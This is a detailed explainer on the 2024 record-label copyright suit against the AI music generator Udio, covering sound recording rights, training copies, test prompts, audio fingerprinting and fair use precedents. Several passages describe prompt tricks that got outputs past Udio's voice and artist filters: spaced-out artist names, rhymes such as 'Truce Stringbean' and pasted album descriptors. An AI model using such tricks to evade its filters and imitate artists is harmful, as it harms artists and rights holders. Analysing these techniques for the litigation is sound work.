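# UMG Recordings v. Uncharted Labs: the major record labels' 2024 copyright suit against Udio

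## The parties, the product and the rights in a recording

On 24 June 2024 twelve record companies sued Uncharted Labs, Inc., the New York company that makes the AI music generator Udio, for copyright infringement. Lawyers on both sides call the company Udio. The record companies filed in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, where Judge Alvin K. Hellerstein presides over the case. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) accuses Udio of copying the labels' recordings in bulk to train the model that produces its music. It also names ten "John Does", unknown parties who may have helped with the copying.

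All twelve plaintiffs belong to the three major record groups. Two are Universal companies (UMG Recordings and Capitol Records), three are Sony companies (Sony Music Entertainment, Arista Music and Arista Records) and seven are Warner companies, including Atlantic, Rhino and Warner Records. Together they claim to own or exclusively control most of the world's commercially valuable recordings. In its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024), Udio says their share is likely well over 75% of the recordings US consumers tend to listen to. Udio has a reason to stress this figure, because it accuses the labels of abusing their market power. The Universal and Warner companies dropped their claims in November 2025, according to a footnote in Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026), leaving the three Sony companies as plaintiffs.

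The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade body, manages the litigation but is not a plaintiff. Its press release, *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024), announced this case and a similar one in federal court in Massachusetts against Suno, Inc., which makes a rival generator. Axios' *Record labels sue two AI startups for copyright infringement* (2024) reported that the labels filed both suits on the same Monday. Many paragraphs in the two complaints are almost identical. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, told reporters that the company's technology makes completely new outputs and does not regurgitate old ones. Udio did not immediately comment, according to ABC News' *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement*.

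### Udio in the spring of 2024

A team of former Google DeepMind researchers launched Udio on 10 April 2024 with $10 million of seed funding, less than eleven weeks before the labels sued. Music Business Worldwide's *New AI-powered ‘instant’ music-making app Udio raises $10m* lists five founders, with David Ding as chief executive, and backers including the rappers will.i.am and Common and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz had recently told the US Copyright Office that training AI on copyrighted material should be lawful as fair use, and the labels later quoted that submission against Udio.

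Udio users type a description of the music they want, which can specify a genre, theme or lyrics. Paying subscribers can also upload a recording as a prompt. Within seconds Udio returns two audio files, which the user can alter with a "remix" feature. At first the service was free, with a limit of 600 files a month. On 8 May 2024 Udio introduced subscriptions, from $10 a month for 1,200 credits to $30 a month for 4,800. One credit buys a 30-second clip, so each clip costs less than a cent. In its answer, Udio admits the launch date, these features and these prices.

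Udio received a letter from the record industry before it introduced subscriptions. Sony Music Entertainment's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the second suit, dates the letter to 25 April 2024, fifteen days after the launch. The letter asked Udio to stop copying or otherwise using the labels' recordings and to provide a complete list of the materials it had used to develop its models. The *Complaint* mentions only Sony companies as senders, but the approach was probably a joint one, because Udio's reply dealt with suppositions made by the RIAA. Udio supplied no list, replying that its training data were "competitively sensitive" and amounted to trade secrets. It also argued that using a copyrighted work inside a technological process to create a non-infringing product is fair use.

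The labels treat this reply as an admission of copying. In their June 2024 complaint, they argue that Udio could easily have said so if it had trained on other, lawfully acquired recordings, and that it would not need a fair use defence if it had not copied theirs. The second argument is weak. Udio quotes more of its letter than the labels do, and the sentence on fair use begins by "assuming without admitting that" the RIAA had guessed right about the training data. Lawyers routinely argue in the alternative, and a conditional defence concedes nothing. Udio's failure to deny the accusation is stronger evidence, but it supports only an inference that Udio copied the recordings.

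The labels also mock Udio's claim of secrecy, because its executives had publicly described the training data as "publicly-available" music. The two positions conflict less than the labels suggest, since Udio can keep its choice of songs private even if every song is public.

### Two copyrights in one song

US law finds two separate works in a recorded song, the musical composition and the sound recording, and record labels usually own the copyright only in the recording. Music publishers usually own or administer the copyright in the composition, which consists of the notes, chords and lyrics. Its author is generally the composer, along with any lyricist. The sound recording is one particular recorded performance, and its author is the performer, the record producer or both. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* explains that copyright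 in the recording is not the same as copyright in the composition, or a substitute for it. Udio's 2024 answer gives the example of a songwriter who writes a new piece that two bands record, which creates three copyrights, one in the song and one in each recording.

The labels sued over sound recordings alone. The National Music Publishers' Association supported the suit in the RIAA's press release, but nobody in this case asserts a publisher's copyright. A melody belongs to the composition, so the labels cannot sue over the melody itself under the rights they have asserted. When a Udio output follows the melody of a famous hit, they can still point to the resemblance as possible evidence of what Udio copied.

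Of the several exclusive rights that copyright gives an owner, the labels rely only on the right to reproduce the work, under section 106(1) of the Copyright Act. Congress defined this right unusually narrowly for sound recordings. When it first gave them federal protection, in 1971, it limited the right to duplication that "directly or indirectly recaptures the actual sounds fixed in the recording". A new recording made from other sounds does not infringe the copyright in an earlier recording, even if it imitates it closely, whereas a photograph can infringe the copyright in an earlier photograph by resembling it too much. The rule for recordings survives in section 114(b) of the Act, and Udio says it allowed Taylor Swift to re-record old albums whose original recordings belonged to someone else. Udio also says the record industry itself wanted the limit, because many in it feared lawsuits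 over records in the same general style. Udio has an interest in telling the history this way, but the statutory text it quotes is clear without it.

So the label's right covers duplicating an audio file of "My Way" but not singing the song in Frank Sinatra's style, though the publishers, who hold the rights in the song itself, may object to the singing.

Even a true duplicate can be lawful. Fair use permits some copying without a licence, and a use that qualifies is not an infringement at all. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* mentions purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and then directs courts to a set of factors, of which there are four:

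- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- the amount and substantiality of the portion used, relative to the whole work
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The labels maintain that none of these favours Udio. Udio has made fair use the centre of its defence.

### The two counts and the relief

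The labels divided their recordings by age because the law treats older and newer recordings differently. The 1971 statute was not retroactive, so ordinary federal copyright covers only sound recordings fixed, meaning first captured in a lasting form, on or after 15 February 1972. The first count alleges direct infringement of these newer recordings. Green Day's "American Idiot", from 2004, belongs to this group.

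The second count concerns recordings from before that date, such as the Temptations' "My Girl". Their owners had to rely on state law until 2018, when the Music Modernization Act added section 1401 to the copyright statute. Under that section, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Unauthorized Use of Pre-1972 Sound Recordings*, anyone who uses such a recording without consent is subject to the same remedies as a copyright infringer. Fair use applies to these recordings too, so Udio can raise its main defence against both counts. Protection lasts until 15 February 2067 for recordings first published after 1956 and fixed before the 1972 cutoff.

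The age of a recording also affects the damages a label can recover. The labels state that they hold registration certificates for the newer recordings on their list and that the Copyright Office has indexed the older ones. Indexing is a condition of statutory damages, a sum per work that the plaintiff can win without proving actual loss. To have a pre-1972 recording indexed, the owner must file a schedule giving the title, the artist and the owner's name. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Pre-1972 Sound Recordings*, statutory damages are available only for unauthorised uses more than ninety days after indexing, a limit that the labels' summary of the rule omits. If Udio copied an old recording before then, the label could still seek its actual losses for that copy under the second count, but not statutory damages.

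The labels ask for the same relief under both counts. They want a declaration that Udio infringed wilfully, and preliminary and permanent injunctions against further infringement. They reserve the choice between statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work and damages based on their actual losses or Udio's profits. They also ask for costs, attorneys' fees, interest and a jury trial. They do not explicitly ask for Udio to delete its model or training data, although their request for whatever equitable relief is "necessary to prevent or restrain infringement" might cover this.

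Exhibit A to the complaint lists recordings that the labels describe as a non-exhaustive sample. They said from the start that they planned to expand the list, and that plan later led to a separate dispute and to Sony's second suit.

### Training copies, and the reservation in paragraph 51

Both counts rest on the copying of recordings to train Udio's model. The labels had not seen inside Udio's systems in June 2024, so they pleaded the process "on information and belief", meaning that they thought it was true but could not yet prove it. According to the labels, Udio first downloads massive numbers of recordings from digital sources. It then removes duplicates and poor-quality files, and may copy the recordings again to convert them to a common format. Next it computes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, which involves copying the recordings into computer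 memory and dividing them into units. Finally it fine-tunes the model, which may require more copies.

On this theory, Udio had infringed before any customer typed a prompt. The labels argue that filters to stop the model from producing close matches would not undo the infringement, because Udio infringed their recordings "the moment it copied them".

Udio describes the same process in milder terms. It says it built a neural network by showing the program many recordings "gathered from publicly available sources", from which the program derived statistical insights. It adds that the finished model does not store copies of any recording. Even if that is right, it does not answer the claim, which concerns the copies Udio made while building the model.

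Neither of the two counts is for imitating a voice, although the labels devote pages to outputs that sound like Bruce Springsteen or Michael Jackson. The labels also did not sue in 2024 over how Udio obtained the audio. They added a claim about copying from YouTube in the amended complaint of October 2025.

The labels also say of Udio's outputs, in paragraph 51 of the June 2024 complaint, that they are "not presently alleging that these outputs themselves infringe", unless discovery, when each side must open its records to the other, reveals that the outputs directly or indirectly recapture portions of the recordings. That last condition closely follows the wording of the 1971 statute. An output could infringe a label's copyright if it contained a fragment of the original audio, but not if it merely sounded like the original.

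Udio's answer overstates this paragraph. It says the labels explicitly disavowed any contention that a Udio output ever infringed their rights, when they had only postponed that claim. Its quotation of the sentence replaces "presently" with an ellipsis and stops before the "unless". Udio's legal argument is stronger. Section 114(b) puts pure imitation outside a sound recording copyright, so the labels have no claim against the outputs unless those contain audio from their recordings, and Udio flatly denies that its outputs contain snippets of existing recordings. It concludes that the whole case is about copies that no member of the public ever heard.

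The labels still cite the sound-alike songs in their complaint as evidence that Udio copied particular recordings into its training data. Udio denies that the songs show this.

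## The test songs and what they prove about the training data

The labels could not see Udio's training data when they sued, so they based their arguments on how companies generally build music models and on what Udio's product returned when they prompted it. Both arguments matter less now than in 2024 because Sony has since examined the data.

### Where training makes copies

In the June 2024 complaint, UMG Recordings and the other labels alleged that Udio copied recordings when it downloaded them and again when it computed the model's parameters, and that it may have made further copies while cleaning the data and fine-tuning the model. This account was generic, and Universal Music Group (2024) described music models in general to the US Copyright Office in much the same terms that December. Sony gave a more specific account in its second complaint in July 2026, after inspecting Udio's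 source code. It alleges that Udio took recordings and their metadata from YouTube, made additional copies when it encoded them into formats its models could use, and has kept the collection for later use. Sony also alleges that only "a portion" of the collection went into training. If so, Udio may hold recordings that never influenced a model, although each download would still be a copy.

### The claim of overfitting

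The labels argued that Udio's training data had to include famous recordings, because Udio could not otherwise produce convincing music. David Ding, then Udio's chief executive, had said that high-quality outputs required training on "a large amount of publicly-available and high-quality music". That makes it likely that Udio copied something from the labels' catalogues, but it does not show which recordings.

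To argue that particular recordings were in the training data, the labels relied on overfitting. A model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it handles new material badly, and one symptom is that it replicates parts of those examples. The labels gave the hypothetical example of a user who asks for "a jazz song about New York" and gets something very close to one of the jazz tracks in the training data.

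The labels could not have known whether Udio's model was overfitted. Measuring overfitting means comparing the model's performance on its training recordings with its performance on recordings it had never processed, and the labels lacked the access to do this. They also complain that Udio makes convincing music in every genre and style, which a badly overfitted model should struggle to do. They only need to show memorisation, meaning that the model can reproduce particular training examples, however well it performs on everything else. Sony seems to have recognised the problem, since its second complaint keeps the passage on overfitting but adds that the models have "indelibly memorized" the recordings in any case.

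A German court has accepted a similar claim about Suno. According to the law firm CMS, Munich Regional Court I ruled on 31 July 2026 that storing protected songs in Suno's model infringes the right of reproduction. The music rights society GEMA brought the case. The judgment is not final, and because it concerns another company's model, it is weak evidence about Udio's. Udio maintains that its model holds no copies of recordings.

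### The melodies

The labels tested Udio by describing well-known recordings, in most cases without naming them. A prompt typically gave the decade, topic, genre and some traits of the artist. The labels also supplied the original lyrics, so that any similarity in melody or rhythm would be easier to hear.

For the Temptations' "My Girl", the labels gave Udio the prompt "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop" and lyrics from the band. "Smokey" suggests Smokey Robinson, who co-wrote the song, and Hitsville was Motown's studio in Detroit. Udio returned a file called "Sunshine Melody". The labels compared one section of it with "My Girl" and found the same chords and a very similar melody and backing vocals. They got similar results with two more outputs, "Tempting Melody" and "My Tempting Girl".

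The labels then transcribed the Udio file and the original side by side in musical notation. They coloured a note red if it had the same pitch and rhythm in both, and orange if only the pitch or only the rhythm matched. Before comparing, they transposed the original into the key of the Udio file. This is a reasonable way to compare tunes, which listeners recognise in any key. But where the keys differed, the Udio file was not simply a copy of the original audio at its original pitch.

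The labels got their largest set of results from Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You", with twelve outputs that they say contain portions of the song. One prompt included a description of Carey and her name with a space between each letter. When given the lyrics, Udio produced chords and a melody that the labels call virtually identical to the original on every line but one. Similar Carey imitations had already attracted public attention, and Udio responded that their creator had exploited a bug that had since been fixed.

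The prompt for Green Day's "American Idiot" included the year, the state of California and the name of the producer, Rob Cavallo. Udio generated "Subliminal Hysteria", in which one line has the same melody as the original and another has a virtually identical one. The match with ABBA's "Dancing Queen" is much shorter. A prompt for a 1970s song about dancing queens by "a Swedish band that rhymes with fabba" produced "Prancing Monarch", in which the phrase "we can jive" has the same pitches as ABBA's "you can jive", a very similar rhythm and almost the same harmonies.

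The labels describe eight more recordings in the body of the complaint:

| Udio output | Recording it resembles | Clues in the prompt | Similarity the labels claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sway With Me" and two others | Michael Bublé, "Sway" | Canadian male singer, 2004, "buble sway", mambo | One line's melody, almost exactly, in several places |
| "The Final Bow" | Frank Sinatra, "My Way" | Sinatra's name, the title, 1969 | Melody of five phrases, and the voice |
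| "Midnight Denial", "Eternal Whisper" | Michael Jackson, "Billie Jean" | 1983, American singer and dancer, five genres | Rhythm and rise and fall of one line; chorus rhythm and vocal style |
| "Excitations", "Good Vibrations" | The Beach Boys, "I Get Around" | For "Excitations": a band from Hawthorne, California, formed in 1961 | The "round, round" hook and its harmonies |
| "Holly Jolly Christmas Wish" | Brenda Lee, "Rocking Around the Christmas Tree" | Not given | Melody |
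| "Jingle Bell Swing" | Bobby Helms, "Jingle Bell Rock" | Not given | A direct reference |
| "Once Heartbroken" | Wham!, "Last Christmas" | Not given | A portion of the song |
| "Season of Cheer" | Andy Williams, "It's the Most Wonderful Time of the Year" | Not given | A portion of the song |

An exhibit lists 19 further outputs that refer to the last four songs.

### The voices

Other prompts produced imitations of singers. Two of the resulting songs convincingly imitate Bruce Springsteen. "Reveries of the Boss" came from a prompt that named him, and "Throne of Stone" came from one asking for an artist whose name rhymes with "Truce Stringbean". A request for a male Motown song about "my girl" produced "Hello to My Queen", which the labels think sounds like the young Michael Jackson. They think "Echo's Dance", from the prompt "1990s pop, king of pop", sounds like an older Jackson. The labels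 do not measure these resemblances and invite the court to listen to the songs.

| Udio output | Artist the labels recognise | How the prompt pointed there |
|---|---|---|
| "Eve of New Lands" | Lin-Manuel Miranda | Name, "my shot", Revolutionary War |
| "Ain't No Sunshine Can Revive (feat. Billie Holiday)" | Billie Holiday | Name |
| "Love Sting'z" | Sting | Name |
| "Dawning Triumph" | Michael Bublé | Name, "feeling good", a chord sequence |
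| "Round the Firelight" | Johnny Cash | Rhyme with "Cohnny Jash" |
| "Stellar Alignment" | Coldplay | Rhyme with "boldplay" |
| "Echos of Yesterday" | The Beatles | Rhyme with "the smeetles", a guitar intro |
| "Beach Boys" | The Beach Boys | Surf rock and close harmony, no name |
| "Leviathan's Plea" | Jon Anderson | 1970s English progressive rock about a whale, no name |
| "Navidad Alegre" | José Feliciano | "feliz", "navidad", Puerto Rican, 1970, no name |

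Udio's users had found a way to do this before the labels sued. On 17 April 2024, a week after the launch, one of them copied the descriptive terms for *Icedancer*, an album by the rapper Bladee, from the music database RateYourMusic.com and pasted them into Udio, which produced a voice like Bladee's. The user's video drew a million views. Others tried the same method, and one got a track that sounded like the rapper Future. Within three hours Udio had removed several of the files. It also temporarily shut down "Manual Mode", a setting that sent prompts to the model without Udio's usual automatic rewriting.

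### Which examples point to a particular recording?

The labels say that Udio could not have produced such similar outputs without training on their recordings. In its 2024 answer, Udio used "My Way" as its example, pointing out that Spotify carries hundreds of recordings of the song, all with the same melody. An output with that melody therefore cannot show that Udio copied Universal's Sinatra recording. Udio added that the melody belongs to the composition, whose rights two unrelated publishers apparently own.

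Udio is right about this, and the objection applies to more songs than "My Way". Bublé's "Sway" is a cover of a song Dean Martin recorded in 1954, and singers re-record the Christmas standards every year. But the labels' prompts supplied words and no tune, so a model that returns the right notes line after line has almost certainly processed some recording of the song. The melodies are therefore good evidence that Udio trained on these songs, but weaker evidence of whose recordings it used. They are more persuasive for "American Idiot", which has few well-known rival versions, than for "My Way".

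A convincing imitation of Springsteen's voice points to his own recordings, because another singer's cover cannot easily explain it, but it does not show which recordings were used. Udio says it released the product only after developing filters to block outputs too similar to an existing artist's voice. That supports the inference, since Udio would have had little need for the filters if its model could not imitate anyone's voice.

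The Carey examples are the labels' best because they combine a nearly identical melody with elements of her voice. Few recordings other than Carey's own could explain both, but more than one of hers could, since she released a new studio version of the song in 2010.

Udio also objected that the labels had broken its terms of service by entering lyrics they had no right to use. This may be relevant to whether ordinary customers would get such results, but not to what the results show about the training data.

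A more serious problem is that the labels reported only their successes. They say their test "sometimes reveals" copied recordings, but not how many prompts they tried or how many songs never appeared. Sony later called the process "painstaking trial and error", which suggests many failures. Those failures would weaken the looser matches, such as the three words from "Dancing Queen", because anyone who tries enough prompts will find some short resemblance. A long, exact match would still count as evidence, since it is very unlikely to happen by chance. The labels also reported no control. They could have run the same test with an unreleased song, which Udio could not have copied, to see how much similarity arises without copying.

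Udio may be able to count the failed attempts from its own records, since the labels ran the prompts on its service. It might not be able to get the labels' records of those attempts. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers against the maker of the chatbot Claude, the court in 2025 declined to make the publishers produce the prompts and outputs from their own investigation, though it left Anthropic free to ask again.

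*Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026) reports that Zachary Bishop, an electronic artist from Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued Udio on 4 December 2026. In August 2025 Bishop had entered only the prompt "Song in the style of Zanther". Bishop alleges that about 30 seconds of the resulting track substantially reproduces the chorus of "Tidal Wave", a Zanther song from 2024. Three later prompts each named a Zanther song, and one of them allegedly produced a similar lead synthesiser line. The first prompt included no lyrics, and a little-known artist's song probably has no covers that the model could have learned from instead. If the resemblance is as close as Bishop says, it is far more direct evidence of training on one particular recording than the "My Way" output is. No court has yet tested the allegation.

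### From "presumably" to fingerprints

In August 2024, Udio told the court that the recordings it trained on "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by the Plaintiffs". It said that many Universal recordings other than "My Way" were probably among them, whether or not "My Way" was. Udio wrote that "this case is not a 'whodunnit'" and promised that the labels could search the training data, all of which it had preserved.

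After the admission, the parties argued about which of the labels' recordings Udio had copied, rather than whether it had copied any. The labels still had to identify the recordings because a label must prove infringement of particular works. Sony eventually inspected the training data in secured rooms at the offices of Udio's outside lawyers. There were too many files to check by ear, so Sony turned to Audible Magic, a company whose audio fingerprinting software identifies recordings.

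Sony says it computed a fingerprint, a compact mathematical signature of the sound, for audio files in the training data. It sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, which compared them with a database of fingerprints from recordings that copyright owners had supplied. Sony regularly sends its own recordings to that database. When a file's fingerprint matched one in the database, Sony concluded that Udio's file reproduced the corresponding recording. It then reviewed the matches and chose about 30,000 recordings to sue over.

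This avoids the "My Way" objection because the fingerprint comes from the sound of one performance, so a cover with the same melody should have a different one. Sony says the process matched hundreds of thousands of files to recordings that Sony or its affiliates own or control. Sony Music's *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the figure as hundreds of thousands of files in one place and hundreds of thousands of recordings in another. The two counts could differ, since several files can contain the same recording.

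Sony gives no error rate for the matching in either of its 2026 complaints, but it cites a 2010 decision in which a court called Audible Magic's technology the most effective available for filtering by content. Udio would also find it awkward to attack the software's reliability, because it has partnered with Audible Magic to identify tracks made with its service.

After a match, the labels must also prove that the recording in Audible Magic's database is the one they registered. Udio (2025) raised this point in a dispute over deposit copies, which owners file with the Copyright Office when they register a work. It argued that many recordings of the same title may exist, and that it did not have to take the labels' word that the registered recording was the one now on sale. The court had ordered the labels to produce the deposit copies, and Universal asked it to reconsider. The check is probably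 a formality for most recent hits, but it could matter for older, poorly documented recordings.

Sony now relies far more on the fingerprint matches than on the test. In its proposed complaint of May 2026, Sony apparently removed "My Girl", "American Idiot" and other examples belonging to Universal and Warner, which had left the case. In its second complaint, Sony describes the test in one paragraph before turning to the fingerprints.

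### The size of the training data

The inspection also gave Sony the total number of audio files in Udio's training data, but the figure is redacted in the public copy of the proposed complaint. Udio (2026) asked the court to keep this number sealed but made no such request for the individual recordings Sony had found. The most concrete argument in the sworn declaration of Udio's current chief executive, Andrew Sanchez (2026), is that competitors could compare their own datasets with the figure and work out how many files a competitive model needs.

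Judge Hellerstein at first granted the request. On 3 June 2026 he vacated that order and invited both sides to argue the question, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music urges court to reject Udio's bid*. Five days later Sony Music filed its opposition, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio's Motion* (2026), which argues that the public has a strong right to see pleadings in full, that disclosing a bare total would reveal nothing about Udio's methods, and that the scale of the copying bears on fair use.

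Sanchez has a point, since the quantity of data is one of the main choices in building a model. But competitors have a rough benchmark, because Suno had already disclosed in 2024 that it trained on "tens of millions" of recordings, according to 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on Essentially All Music*.

The total does not seem to have become public. In its July 2026 complaint, Sony referred only to "millions" of copyrighted recordings and noted that everything it used from discovery in the first case was already on the public docket, so the exact figure was probably still sealed then.

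### The prompt and output logs

Sony is waiting for a sample of Udio's logs, which record what users typed and what Udio generated in response. On 1 December 2026, Judge Jeannette A. Vargas ordered Udio to produce the sample by 18 December, according to the docket entry quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The two sides had jointly asked to move the deadline from 20 November. They have hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative, but neither their request nor the order gives the sample's size.

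The logs could provide a count of ordinary requests to compare with the close copies, which the labels' test lacks, and show how often users name an artist or paste in existing lyrics. Sanchez said in May 2026 that more than 90% of users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song. If that is right, prompts that aim at existing music are normal use of the product, and Udio can hardly dismiss them all as lawyers' tricks.

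The size of the sample will limit what it can rule out. If 10,000 randomly chosen outputs contained no close copy, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The labels put Udio's output at 864,000 files a day in 2024, so that rate would mean up to about 260 close copies daily. Courts have ordered much larger samples in other cases. The court in the Anthropic case required 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs, and a judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

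The sample's period also matters, because outputs from recent months would provide little evidence about the model of spring 2024, before Udio fixed what it called a bug. If any output in the sample contains audio from one of Sony's recordings, Sony could bring the claim against outputs, which the labels held back in paragraph 51.

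## Whether copying recordings to train a model is fair use

Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone imitate the sounds of an existing recording, and this limit on copyright shapes the whole dispute over fair use. According to Udio's 2024 answer, the record industry lobbied through the 1950s and 1960s for federal copyright in recordings, mainly to stop people selling copied records, and Congress added this limit in 1971 to settle fears of lawsuits over style. A legal commentator noted at the time that judges would not have to compare one performer's style with another's.

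Section 114(b) shifts the focus of the case from Udio's outputs to the copies Udio made before it had a product to sell. The section does not shield Udio from liability for those copies, because downloading an audio file duplicates the actual sounds, so Udio needs fair use to excuse them.

The rule leaves one uncertainty about outputs because it requires the new recording to consist "entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", and a label could argue that audio computed from its recordings is not independent of them. Sony does not make this argument in its second complaint.

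### The argument from unseen copies

Udio argues that its training copies are fair use because the public never hears them and the product Udio makes with them does not infringe. It says courts have always accepted such "intermediate" copying as fair use, and wrote in August 2024 that none had decided otherwise in the 233 years since the first US copyright statute.

The labels do not dispute that the copies are never made public. The claim that the product does not infringe holds only for the labels' own rights, since music publishers could still sue over a copied melody. The claim about past decisions depends on how closely those cases resemble this one.

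*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) matters most because it comes from the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in New York. Google scanned millions of whole library books so that people could search them and see short snippets. Udio also copied whole works on a huge scale for a commercial service. But Google's service helped people find existing books, while Udio makes new music that people can listen to instead of existing recordings.

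*Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 Ninth Circuit decision, is closer to Udio's case on competition. Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own competing games run on Sega's console. The court allowed the copying because Accolade had no other way to learn the code's functional requirements, which copyright does not protect. Udio can argue that it also copied protected works to learn something unprotected, musical style. The comparison is weaker for the final products, because Accolade's programmers wrote their own games, while Udio's model generates songs from what it derived from the recordings.

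*Google v. Oracle* (2021) binds every federal court but resembles this case least. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code into Android, where they remained, so the copying was not intermediate. Udio says Android competed directly with Oracle's product, but the Supreme Court accepted that Android was not a market substitute for it. Udio's other examples, an image search engine and a plagiarism detector, also did not compete with the works they copied.

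Udio's claim about 233 years is also out of date. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross, a start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, because the engine returned only passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns. Even so, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was not fair use. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Bibas considered the intermediate-copying cases different because they concerned functional code that the defendants had to copy to innovate.

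The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw. Before the appeal, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that Ross's system was not generative and that headnotes involve relatively little creativity. The first difference helps Udio, which can argue that its model makes something new, but the second helps Sony because recorded songs are far more creative than legal summaries.

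### Purpose, creativity and amount

Udio's 2024 answer did not respond to the labels' fair use arguments factor by factor, and it dismissed most of their fair use paragraphs as legal conclusions that needed no response. Its replies on each factor have to be drawn from the general argument at the start of that filing.

The labels rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) to argue that the purpose of Udio's use weighs against fair use. Warhol had based a portrait of Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and the foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine for an issue about the musician. The Supreme Court held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith, because photographers license portraits for the same purpose and the foundation's use was commercial. The labels argue that Udio's songs likewise entertain the same listeners as the originals, and that Udio earns more as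 it generates more files.

Udio says it used the recordings "as data to mine and analyze" so that people could make their own songs. One of its examples is "BBL Drizzy", a song a comedian made with Udio, which the producer Metro Boomin sampled and Drake then rapped over. Sony now cites the same song as proof that Udio's outputs compete with commercial recordings.

Both descriptions are accurate, so the answer depends largely on whether the court focuses on the analysis or on the product Udio built with it. Two federal judges in California focused on what the model learned. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2024 suit by authors, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that training Claude on books was highly transformative, meaning the copying served a new purpose. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed about Meta's Llama models that week in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But a language model can also write code and answer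 questions, while Udio only makes music, so Sony has a stronger argument about purpose than the authors had.

The nature of the copied works favours the labels, since songs are at the core of copyright protection. Udio can reply that it wanted the unprotected patterns in them, but this hardly makes the recordings less creative. In *Ross*, this factor and the amount copied both favoured the start-up, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The start-up still lost because Bibas gave more weight to purpose and market harm.

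The labels alleged in 2024 that Udio copied at least the most important parts of each recording, and Sony strengthened the claim in 2026 by alleging that Udio copied whole recordings. They cite *Authors Guild* in support, although Google won that case despite copying entire books. The Second Circuit gave more weight to how much of each book Google made available to the public. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains that Judge Bibas applied that test in Ross's favour. The same test should help Udio if its outputs contain no audio from the original recordings.

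### Lost sales, lost licence fees and dilution

The labels allege three kinds of market harm, and the case for each is different.

The simplest market harm would be a customer using a Udio song instead of a particular recording. A film-maker who wants a soul track could generate a sound-alike for almost nothing. A producer could sample a Udio song instead of paying to sample a real one, which is roughly what happened with "BBL Drizzy". The labels also complain that "Reveries of the Boss", one of the Springsteen imitations, was available on Spotify and Amazon beside Springsteen's own records. They have given examples but no figures for lost sales.

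Udio replies that the industry has always resisted new technology, noting that musicians campaigned against records in the 1930s and synthesisers in the 1960s, and that the RIAA backed an attempt to stop video recorder sales. This history does not answer the labels' complaint about copying, because building a synthesiser did not require copying a record catalogue. Udio's better reply is that Congress chose to allow imitation. The Second Circuit held in *Authors Guild* that a lost sale generally does not count against fair use if the buyer only wanted something copyright does not protect, such as a fact found in a snippet. A court could treat the sound of a singer's voice in the same way.

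#### Is the claim for lost training licences circular?

The second alleged injury is the fee Udio would have paid for permission to train. But every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee for that use. If the missing fee always counted as harm, this factor would favour the owner in every case, before the court had decided whether the owner was entitled to the fee. According to the Third Circuit argument transcript (2026), Ross's lawyer raised this objection in June and added that nobody else had used headnotes for AI. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports Thomson Reuters's reply that Ross had paid a third party for training material after failing to get a licence.

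The Second Circuit tried to avoid this circularity in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about scientists at an oil company who photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It found that publishers already had a working system for selling permission to photocopy, and it ruled against Texaco even though the public never saw the copies.

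Sony says Udio's own conduct shows that a market for training licences exists. Udio has signed agreements covering training data with Universal, Warner, Merlin, Kobalt, Believe and the National Music Publishers' Association. In April 2024, its terms of service already required users to let it train on whatever they uploaded. These facts help Sony but do not settle the question. A company facing lawsuits may buy a licence for safety without believing it needs one, and a market in 2026 is weaker evidence of what Udio could have bought when it first trained its model.

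The labels' argument about lost licence fees faces a further obstacle in the Second Circuit, which held in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) that owners cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use merely because they would like to sell licences for it. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the authors' claims for lost training fees, while Bibas accepted Thomson Reuters' claim after finding that Ross's use was not transformative. The labels' argument will probably also depend on whether the New York court finds Udio's use transformative.

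#### Harm from sheer volume

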